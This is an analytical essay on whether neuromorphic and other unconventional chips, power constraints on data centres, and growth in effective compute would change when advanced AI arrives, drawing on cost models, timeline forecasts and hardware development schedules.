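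Updating a model to teach it one fact can damage its knowledge of others, and Olin-Ammentorp finds that no method yet lets a large language model select and update the right weights efficiently. This is a gap in the algorithms, so a chip that learns locally needs a good learning rule just as much as a GPU does.

If somebody found such a rule, though, the chip could become very important. Suppose every user had a model that kept learning from them. The weights would soon differ between users, so a data centre could no longer batch their requests and would lose the 44-fold energy saving that Verma measured. Chips that keep weights next to the arithmetic would avoid much of the extra energy use, provided they could also rewrite the weights often, which memristors do badly. Developers could instead give each user a small adapter and share the rest of the model, which would preserve most of the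 benefit of batching. The new chip's advantage would then depend on whether adapters could hold everything a user's model needed to learn.

**Learning from little data** also depends mainly on the algorithm, because the same learning rule needs about as many examples on a spiking chip as on a GPU. A new chip could make a more data-efficient rule practical to run, but researchers would first have to find such a rule.

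### Small machines in the real world

Many neuromorphic researchers would say that all this judges their work by a goal they don't share. Olin-Ammentorp, who would rather see new kinds of AI outside data centres than more efficient arithmetic, compares today's AI to a large airliner. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but until there were drones, no aircraft could deliver one small parcel as a carrier pigeon does. A machine in a field or a collapsed building likewise has to react in time and learn as conditions change, with little power and perhaps no network connection.

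Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*. They emphasise uses where size, weight and power are limited, and say that the features of neuromorphic chips, including local learning, are no "magical solution". They think engineers could reach the same improvements without copying biology, although copying it should be quicker, so brain-like hardware would not be necessary.

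This is a good reason to build the chips. SpiNNaker2 and Speck have already shown very low energy use on small networks that run continuously. But the pigeon comparison also partly weakens the case for brain-like hardware, since the drone that finally took over the pigeon's job has propellers and ordinary electronics. Conventional chips for small devices are improving too, and may meet this need first.

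Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment", and note that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, so a breakthrough could come from a small neuromorphic system. But AlexNet convinced other researchers by clearly beating their methods in an image-recognition contest they were also trying to win. A neuromorphic equivalent might be a robot that learns its way around a new house in an afternoon, remembers it a month later, and outperforms the best robot running on a GPU board that uses the same power.

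Such a robot could affect the date of general AI even though most intellectual work doesn't require a body. Its learning rule might work for large models in data centres. Thousands of these robots could collect the physical experience that today's training data lacks, and if their chips were digital, they could pool what they learned by copying weights. Robots that relied on Hinton's mortal computation couldn't do that, but they could send their recordings to a data centre to train models on conventional chips.

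## The claim that energy will stop progress on conventional chips

Even if general intelligence doesn't need brain-like hardware, AI companies might run out of electricity for the chips they already use. Extropic has made this its main argument since 2025, when it wrote that scaling AI would take a major breakthrough in either energy production or energy efficiency. In summer 2026 it predicted that, without a new kind of computing, the curve of progress "will bend and local progress will plateau". In a press release that July, its chief executive, Guillaume Verdon, called energy the "binding constraint" on AI (Extropic, 2026). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank with no chip to sell, also starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else does.

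The argument is that more capable AI needs ever more computation and therefore more power, that the power supply can't grow fast enough, and that conventional chips can't improve fast enough to make up the difference. If so, only a radically more efficient chip could keep progress going.

The first two premises fit recent history. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, even though chips have become more efficient. That trend reflects what companies chose to build, so it doesn't prove that models can't improve in other ways. The other two premises are more doubtful, and separating the cost of energy from the supply of power helps to test them.

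### Energy as a cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Energy made up 2 to 6% of the total, compared with 47 to 64% for hardware and 29 to 49% for research staff. The paper also estimated the cost of the final training run alone, excluding staff, for a larger group of models released up to 2023. On average, 44% of that cost went on AI chips, 29% on other server components, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy.

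The share is similar in a newer model by Epoch AI of a typical American data centre with NVIDIA's GB200 servers and one gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the buildings and servers spread over their lifetimes. Using the model's inputs, the electricity bill is:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $590 million a year

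The 1.14 allows for cooling and other overhead, and the 0.71 is the average share of capacity in use. Energy is therefore about 7% of the annual cost.

If electricity were free and chips cost the same, training at this site would be 7% cheaper, and the same budget would buy 7.5% more computation. Cottier and colleagues found that spending on the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate budgets grow by 7.5% in about a month. Halving the price of the hardware would reduce the cost of a training run far more, by 45% on the older figures.

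An efficient chip would save somewhat more than free electricity would, because it would also need less cooling and fewer substations. At the price of about $12 million per megawatt that builders were offering in 2025, the building adds roughly $1.6 billion a year to costs. If the chip used almost no power and the operator needed almost none of that building, the total saving would be about 25%. The same budget would then buy a third more computation, an increase equal to about four months' growth in spending.

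Because electricity is a small share of the cost, companies can also afford expensive power. If the price of electricity tripled, the site would cost only 14% more to run.

### Evidence that power is scarce

Companies can't always buy power when and where they want it. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Ostrovsky says American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, while all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

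Connecting a large site to the grid can take longer than designing a new chip. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) reports that connection requests for 200 megawatts or more were taking over 55 months to process. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that in 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. National totals can hide local shortages. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* says the constraint is getting a lot of power on time and at the right point in the grid.

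The International Energy Agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. But the agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also finds that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth less likely in the near term.

Local opposition is growing too. The IEA reports that communities are resisting data centre projects as worries about affordability and the environment rise, and that the large number of applications is straining planning and regulatory systems. More efficient chips might not reduce this opposition, because a company could put more of them on the same site and use just as much power.

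Some of the evidence overstates the power shortage. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that developers file speculative and duplicate requests for grid connections, so the queues exaggerate real demand. The shortage is also partly an American problem. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, who toured China's AI centres and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given".

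Data centres have also kept growing. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 240 MW of power capacity in October 2025 and about 824 MW by November 2026. The largest site that month, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be slower than the recent doubling every ten months, but Epoch AI lists only projects under construction, so a larger one could still appear.

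### What efficiency is worth when power is fixed

Suppose a site has 1 GW and the utility won't supply any more. The amount of computation it can do is:

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

When a site's power supply is fixed, doubling the efficiency of the whole site doubles its computation, so an efficient system is worth far more than what it saves on electricity.

A better chip improves only part of the site, though. For every watt that goes to the GPUs, Epoch AI allows 0.53 watts for the rest of the server, another 14% for other computing equipment, and up to 40% on top of that for cooling and power distribution. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 and 1.4 gives 2.44 watts in total, so the GPUs use about 41% of the site's peak power. Amdahl's law then gives these gains:

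| Improvement in the chip's efficiency | More computation if nothing else improves | More computation if cooling and power losses also shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.40 times |
| 10 times | 1.58 times | 2.07 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.69 times | 2.34 times |

Even a chip a thousand times more efficient would only slightly more than double the site's computation unless the servers and network around it also became more efficient. Chips that keep their weights in place might need less of that equipment, but their developers would have to demonstrate this on a complete system.

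### Ways to get more power

Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way, according to Ostrovsky. But the turbines can pollute the air nearby, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply around xAI's site in Memphis. Orders for gas turbines also rose by 70% in 2025, so new buyers may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site power requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site power worldwide by 2030, which would help but is far less than the 100 GW that American AI data centres might need.

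Another possibility is to use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at those times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University estimate of roughly 100 GW for flexible sites. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

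A government could also direct power to a single project. Epoch AI considered a national AI programme with a 7.4 GW site, which would use about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania. It expected chips to be scarcer than energy for such a project, at least for a while.

### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 10 GW in one place may be able to get a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. Epoch AI worked out how to train one model this way, using 23 sites near gas power plants with spare capacity and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre:

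1. Every site has a copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data.
2. Each site calculates how its share of the data would change the weights.
3. The sites exchange these changes and combine them.
4. Every site updates its copy, and the cycle repeats.

The exchange has to be fast, because all the sites wait for it. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion weights, about 26 times as many as Kimi K3, and a little under five seconds of calculation per cycle. At 16 bits per weight, with links that carry 6 million billion bits a second and a delay of 0.024 seconds along the fibre, the exchange takes:

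(72 × 10¹² × 16) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

That adds at most five days to a 100-day training run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

This calculation describes a system that nobody has built, but companies have tried smaller versions. NVIDIA has tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. Splitting training across sites means more equipment that can fail, more complicated software, and permits from many local authorities. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to enlarge single sites first. It concludes that power is unlikely to slow the growth of AI significantly.

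Most research doesn't need one very large site. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which a company can run at separate sites, wherever it has power.

### If the power supply stopped growing

None of these measures creates unlimited power. If the supply stopped growing completely, progress would slow, but it wouldn't have to stop.

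Ordinary chips keep becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computation per watt has therefore grown about 1.4 times each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also puts the annual improvement in hardware efficiency at 40%. At that rate, chips would become ten times as efficient in about seven years and reach the estimated limit of ordinary silicon, about 130 times the B200's efficiency, in a little over 14 years. A new chip that took five years to reach data centres would have to compete with conventional chips five times as efficient as today's.

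Algorithms are improving faster. S&P Global (2026) reports that the computation needed for a given level of performance in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, halves about every eight months. Combining these rates gives a rough idea of how much a freeze in power would matter:

| Source of growth | Yearly growth if power keeps doubling | Yearly growth if power is frozen |
|---|---|---|
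| Power | 2 times | None |
| Computation per watt | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Combined | About 8 times | About 4 times |

At these rates, a gain that would have taken two years would take about three. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computation to find and test better algorithms. In a freeze, a system that did ten times as much computation per watt would be worth about 20 months of growth. When money is the only limit, free electricity is worth about one month's growth in spending. The value of an efficient chip therefore depends heavily on how scarce power is.

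### Enough power for everyone

Extropic also argues that serving advanced models to everyone all the time would take vastly more energy than people can produce. *Where Does the Energy Go?* gives a figure of 29.8 joules per token for a whole Blackwell computer. At that rate, giving each of 8 billion people a model that constantly generates 100 tokens a second would take about 24,000 GW. The IEA's projections imply average electricity use of about 3,600 GW worldwide in 2030, so Extropic is right if everyone uses a model that needs 29.8 joules per token. If everyone instead used Llama-3.1-8B on H100s that each serve 64 requests at once, the GPUs would need only about 73 GW.

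The IEA finds that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But companies keep introducing more demanding uses, such as agents and video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Efficient chips could let many more people use these systems, but a laboratory could build the first general AI without serving everyone, although revenue from users helps pay for its research.

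### What else a new chip would need

To take full advantage of a tenfold gain in efficiency, the operator of a 1 GW site would need ten times as much computing hardware. At today's hardware prices per unit of computation, the site's annual cost would rise from $8.5 billion to roughly $65 billion. Money would then become the limit, so the new chip would have to be cheap as well as efficient.

An unconventional chip would also need enough memory, and one that used the same high-bandwidth memory as GPUs would face the same shortage. Extropic's Z1 stores its own parameters, but only 215,904 of them. The planned cluster of about 3,700 chips would hold about 800 million, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. The chips also have to work together, and Extropic says much of the remaining work is in the systems that control its chips and connect them to one another and to conventional computers.

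Extropic's strongest argument is about manufacturing. Makers of advanced AI chips compete for the same modern production lines, most of them outside the United States. Extropic says its circuits do more with fewer transistors, so its chips can be made on older lines, which have plenty of capacity in the United States. If so, these chips could add to the world's supply of computing instead of taking production from GPUs. Extropic has successfully tested versions of its X0 chip from two factories, and it plans to make a successor to the Z1 in the United States. The US Department of Commerce has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million towards this work, about as much as Epoch AI's 1 GW data centre costs in three days.

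Older production lines relieve the shortage only if the new chips can do the work that GPUs do now. Extropic acknowledges that developers would first have to make a "great algorithmic migration" to its hardware. A laboratory short of power today could get help sooner from a more efficient digital chip that can already run its models, such as Google's Ironwood TPU.

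## How hardware enters forecasts of advanced AI

Most forecasts of advanced AI represent hardware with a single number, usually the amount of computation a dollar buys. They don't model spiking, memristor or probabilistic chips separately, so a new chip can change the forecast date only by changing that number. How far the date moves depends on how quickly the forecast's other inputs are growing.

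### Effective compute

Forecasters combine money, hardware and software in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same performance with less computation. If a laboratory spends twice as much, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and finds a method that needs a third of the computation, its effective compute grows 9-fold (2 × 1.5 × 3).

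Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for the first two factors. For the third, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training a frontier model | 3.5 times | about 45% |
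| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | about 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times | about 40% |
| Effective compute | about 15 times | |

The shares compare the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. The algorithmic figure is the least certain. The halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, or growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, 3 and 4 times a year.

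The factors also affect one another. A laboratory with more computation can get more out of the same idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which dividing a model into experts saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient.

Epoch AI finds that since 2018 the speed of the chips in large training runs has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69, and the length of the runs by 1.53. Faster chips therefore account for about 27% of the growth in training computation, more chips for 40%, and longer runs for 33%.

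The hardware number already includes specialised chips, because Epoch AI averages the performance per dollar of GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, weighted by how much buyers spend on each. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times the peak performance of a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. Part of that difference is NVIDIA's profit margin, which is included in the GB300's price, while the TPU's price is what Google pays to have it made. The average excludes chips from Groq and Cerebras.

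It also relies on peak speeds, which may not reflect improvements in memory and software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

Some of this growth can't last. Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in effective compute would fall from about 15-fold a year to about tenfold. The leading laboratories have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Once a few laboratories have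 most of the chips, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production.

### What the models do with the hardware number

Early forecasts of advanced AI were based almost entirely on hardware. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second and expected cheap computers to match it in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used an estimate of 10¹⁶, expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second at the end of 2025, close to Moravec's number and about 1/100 of Kurzweil's.

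Kurzweil expected a new kind of chip, based on three-dimensional molecular computing, to take over when ordinary transistors stopped shrinking and keep the price trend going. He had already assumed its success when he set the date in his forecast, so its failure would have meant a delay.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" also accounted for spending and algorithmic progress. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the brain, a human lifetime and evolution, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. The median estimate was 2050. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, falling by at most a factor of about a million this century.

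At that pace, hardware takes about 50 years to reach the ceiling. A new kind of chip that broke through the ceiling would therefore hardly affect the 2050 median, though it would matter in the scenarios that need the most computation. A chip that immediately made computation ten times cheaper would have a larger effect, bringing the date forward by about two and a half years. This is because Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that spending would double every two years. Together with hardware progress, these multiply effective computation by about 2.5 each year, so a tenfold gain equals about two and a half years of progress.

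Chips have improved a little faster than Cotra assumed, and spending has grown far faster. Because all the factors multiply, when one grows faster than expected, a given improvement in another brings advanced AI forward by less time.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) starts from the same kind of training requirement, but hardware progress no longer follows a fixed trend. Chips and algorithms instead improve according to how much research goes into them, and AI gradually takes over that research. The model calculates the time between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. It has no separate variable for unconventional chips, so a new one would appear as unusually fast hardware progress. Such a chip would save the most time if it arrived early, because the extra computation would let AI speed up research sooner. Later, algorithms improve so quickly that the same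 chip would save much less time.

The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25 times a year, with chips improving 1.35 times and production growing 1.65 times. The leading company's capacity grows 3.4 times a year, which would fall to about 2.5 times if chips stopped improving. The forecast includes specialised chips only for inference, where they let the company run about a million copies of its best AI at well above human thinking speed, so they affect what happens after the breakthrough more than its timing.

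The AI Futures Project's newer forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), takes projections of computation as inputs and doesn't model AI speeding up chip design. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. This change to one assumption about software moved the date further than a tenfold better chip probably would. The project has since updated its timelines, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, cite the update as a reason why slowing AI development is urgent.

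METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a similar picture with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If computation keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. This forecast does not depend on a new kind of chip.

### How much time a gain is worth

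The value of a single improvement in hardware follows from the growth rate. Suppose effective compute is now C and grows g times a year, and general AI needs an amount C*. The wait in years is:

t = ln(C* / C) / ln(g)

A chip that multiplies effective compute by G changes C to G × C. The new wait is shorter by:

time saved = ln(G) / ln(g)

The requirement C* cancels out, so the result is the same however much computation general AI needs, provided it needs at least G times today's amount.

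| Gain (G) | Years saved if g = 4 | Years saved if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 2 |

The second column is close to what would happen if the power supply stopped growing, and the third is close to the current rate without longer training runs. Even a hundredfold gain in the whole of effective compute is worth only a few years. These are upper limits as long as algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the chips, and several things make the real shift smaller:

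- Chips are only part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues put them at 44% of the cost of a training run without staff, so chips at a tenth of the price would make the run about 1.7 times cheaper. At tenfold yearly growth, that is worth less than three months.
- GPUs keep improving. At 1.49 times a year, they would reduce a tenfold lead in performance per dollar to 1.4-fold in five years.
- Buyers switch gradually. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 went from about 20% to 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's chip data between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. They could already run GPU software, which most unconventional chips can't.
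- The gain may apply only to inference, or only to one kind of model.
- General AI may be waiting for data or an idea. In that case computation is not what sets the date.

A technology that kept improving faster than GPUs would shorten the wait for general AI more than a one-time jump would. Suppose general AI needed 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year (g = 10), reaching that level would take three years. If the yearly improvement factor for chips doubled, g would rise to 20 and the wait would fall to 2.3 years.

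### When computation grows more slowly

Under this formula, a given gain saves more time when growth is slower. At g = 2, a tenfold gain would save 3.3 years.

In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the subject is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

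Y is the time horizon, C the computation used for training, A the efficiency of the algorithms, and E the computation used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computation for experiments, and β accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Eventually, the efficiency of the algorithms grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computation for experiments. If computation then grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast.

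The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. A tenfold increase in training computation lengthened the time horizon by a similar factor in each family, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive because they tested only two families.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that computation will grow more slowly from about 2028. It predicts that models will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slower growth.

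This makes a new chip more valuable than the table suggests. If progress in algorithms depends on computation, g should be the growth in computation alone. With computation growing 5 times a year, a tenfold gain in all the computation for training and experiments would be worth 1.4 years, compared with about ten months if algorithms improved on their own. In the model, computation limits research, and extra researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of it. This assumption is one of the main points on which forecasters disagree.

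Experts also seem to think that chips have mattered a great deal. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of the researchers how AI progress would have differed if one input had been halved over the previous decade, such as funding, training data, researchers' effort or the fall in the price of computation. Respondents thought each change would have reduced progress substantially, and that halving the fall in price would have reduced it most.

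Hardware has a smaller role in the formula. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2016. With half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, the gain would have been about sixfold, and the same performance would cost about six times as much today. At recent growth rates, that is a delay of less than a year. The experts may have been thinking of effects the formula leaves out, such as cheap chips attracting money and people. They were also asked about ordinary progress in chips, so their answers are weak evidence of how much an unconventional chip would add.

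### The evidence from 2026

The cost of using AI is falling much faster than the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

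Chips that improve by a factor of 1.49 a year explain only about 16% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better models, better software and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes it to the same mix of causes. The cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when the score is first reached, but by only 4.7 a year after two years, so competition probably matters most at first. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the reduction.

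If the cost of reaching a score that models have already achieved falls 13-fold a year, a chip that made inference ten times cheaper would equal about 11 months of that decline. The decline shows how quickly a capability spreads once it exists, but not when the next one will arrive.

METR's time horizons track new capabilities more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

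Growth in computation alone doesn't explain this acceleration, so something else must have sped up. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizons that double almost twice as fast would require computation to grow by a factor of about 23 a year instead of 5, and Epoch AI's figures show no such increase.

Better chips had little to do with an earlier acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Chip performance per dollar was then growing at only 6% a year. Companies had bought a huge number of chips in 2023, though, so extra computation may well have helped.

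The sharpest change is in pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, before any reinforcement learning, predict text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the error, measured as log-perplexity, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. There was no matching change in hardware, and NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

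Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could manipulate it. The steep part of the curve also covers less than a year at one company.

AI itself may be part of the explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment of Anthropic, in which METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If algorithms are improving faster, g is higher than in the table and a better chip saves less time.

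The same trend could make chips more valuable in one way. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Running models is becoming a large part of research, so a chip that made inference much cheaper or faster could speed up the search for algorithms even if it couldn't train a model. Digital chips such as Cerebras's can already do this, but unconventional chips can't yet run the models researchers use.

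### Hardware overhang

An older argument concerns how suddenly AI would advance rather than when. If computation keeps getting cheaper while nobody knows how to build general AI, the computers to run it on a huge scale will already exist when somebody finds the algorithm. Millions of capable systems would then appear almost at once. The unused computing capacity is called a hardware overhang. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out a version of the argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010).

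The size of the overhang depends on how much computation the algorithm needs. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in early 2026. If a human-level system needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, those chips could run about 20 million such systems, ignoring memory. If it needed 10¹⁷, they could run about 200,000. If the same money bought ten times as much computing power, either number would be ten times larger, but the algorithm would not be discovered any sooner.

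AI companies now use computation about as fast as they can buy it, and they find better algorithms by running large experiments. Capabilities have therefore risen along with computation. The original picture doesn't describe this very well, because it assumed that computers would be powerful enough for advanced AI before anyone knew how to build it, and that capabilities would stay at zero until someone did.

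A smaller overhang remains because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so a cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could in principle generate 45 trillion in the next 100 days. That is roughly as much as a million people would produce by talking nonstop for the same period. The real number would be lower because generation uses GPUs less efficiently than training, though inference chips would raise it.

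An overhang can also build up inside one company. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers this as the simplest explanation for OpenAI's pretraining curve. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and chip supply kept growing. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ideas and much more computation within a few months. The sevenfold acceleration would then be partly catch-up, and the rate should fall again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

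A new kind of chip could also create an overhang. If developers needed years to adapt their models to it and then succeeded, a large gain would arrive all at once, perhaps when AI was already close to human level. General AI might arrive only a few months sooner, but people would have less time to respond to what followed.

### Two forecasts and their assumptions about computation

Well-informed people still disagree by a decade or more about when advanced AI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

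The researcher Ege Erdil co-wrote both the estimate of algorithmic progress used above and the estimate of how far ordinary silicon can improve. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel's argument relies on AI finding better methods quickly, as it has found proofs. This requires enough computation to run many AI researchers and test their ideas, which existing kinds of chip can provide. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on testing, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea about training may take a large and expensive run.

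Erdil has argued in earlier work that such experiments limit progress, so automating the researchers would not by itself cause an explosion. If so, the date depends much more on how fast computation grows. A tenfold gain would equal over three years of growth if computation only doubled each year, and there would be more than a decade to introduce it. On Patel's forecast, the gain would have to reach data centres by about 2030 to affect the date.

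## How soon a new kind of chip could matter

A tenfold better chip might bring general AI a year or two sooner in the forecasts above, but only once it is running in large numbers. That usually happens years after the first device works in a laboratory, and GPUs keep improving in the meantime.

### From a working device to a data centre

Designing a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor*. They work at Verkor, a start-up that automates chip design, so they have a reason to stress how hard conventional design is. Often more than half of the money goes on verification, which means checking the design for mistakes, because a faulty circuit can't be fixed by sending out an update.

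The finished design then goes to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, stencils for printing the circuits. For one of the most advanced processes, a set costs more than $30 million, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). A serious mistake can mean paying for new masks and waiting for another batch of chips.

| Step | Time | Example |
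|---|---|---|
| Get a new device to work reliably | Years, or decades for a new material | HP's memristor |
| Build a test chip | 2 to 3 years | Extropic's X0 |
| Design and check the full chip | 18 to 36 months | A leading-edge processor |
| Manufacture the first samples | About 6 months | OpenAI's Jalapeño |
| Add memory, links and compilers | Months to years, partly alongside the design | |
| Adapt models to the chip | Little if it runs today's models, unknown if it doesn't | Z1T |
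| Reach high volume | About 2 years after tape-out | Jalapeño |

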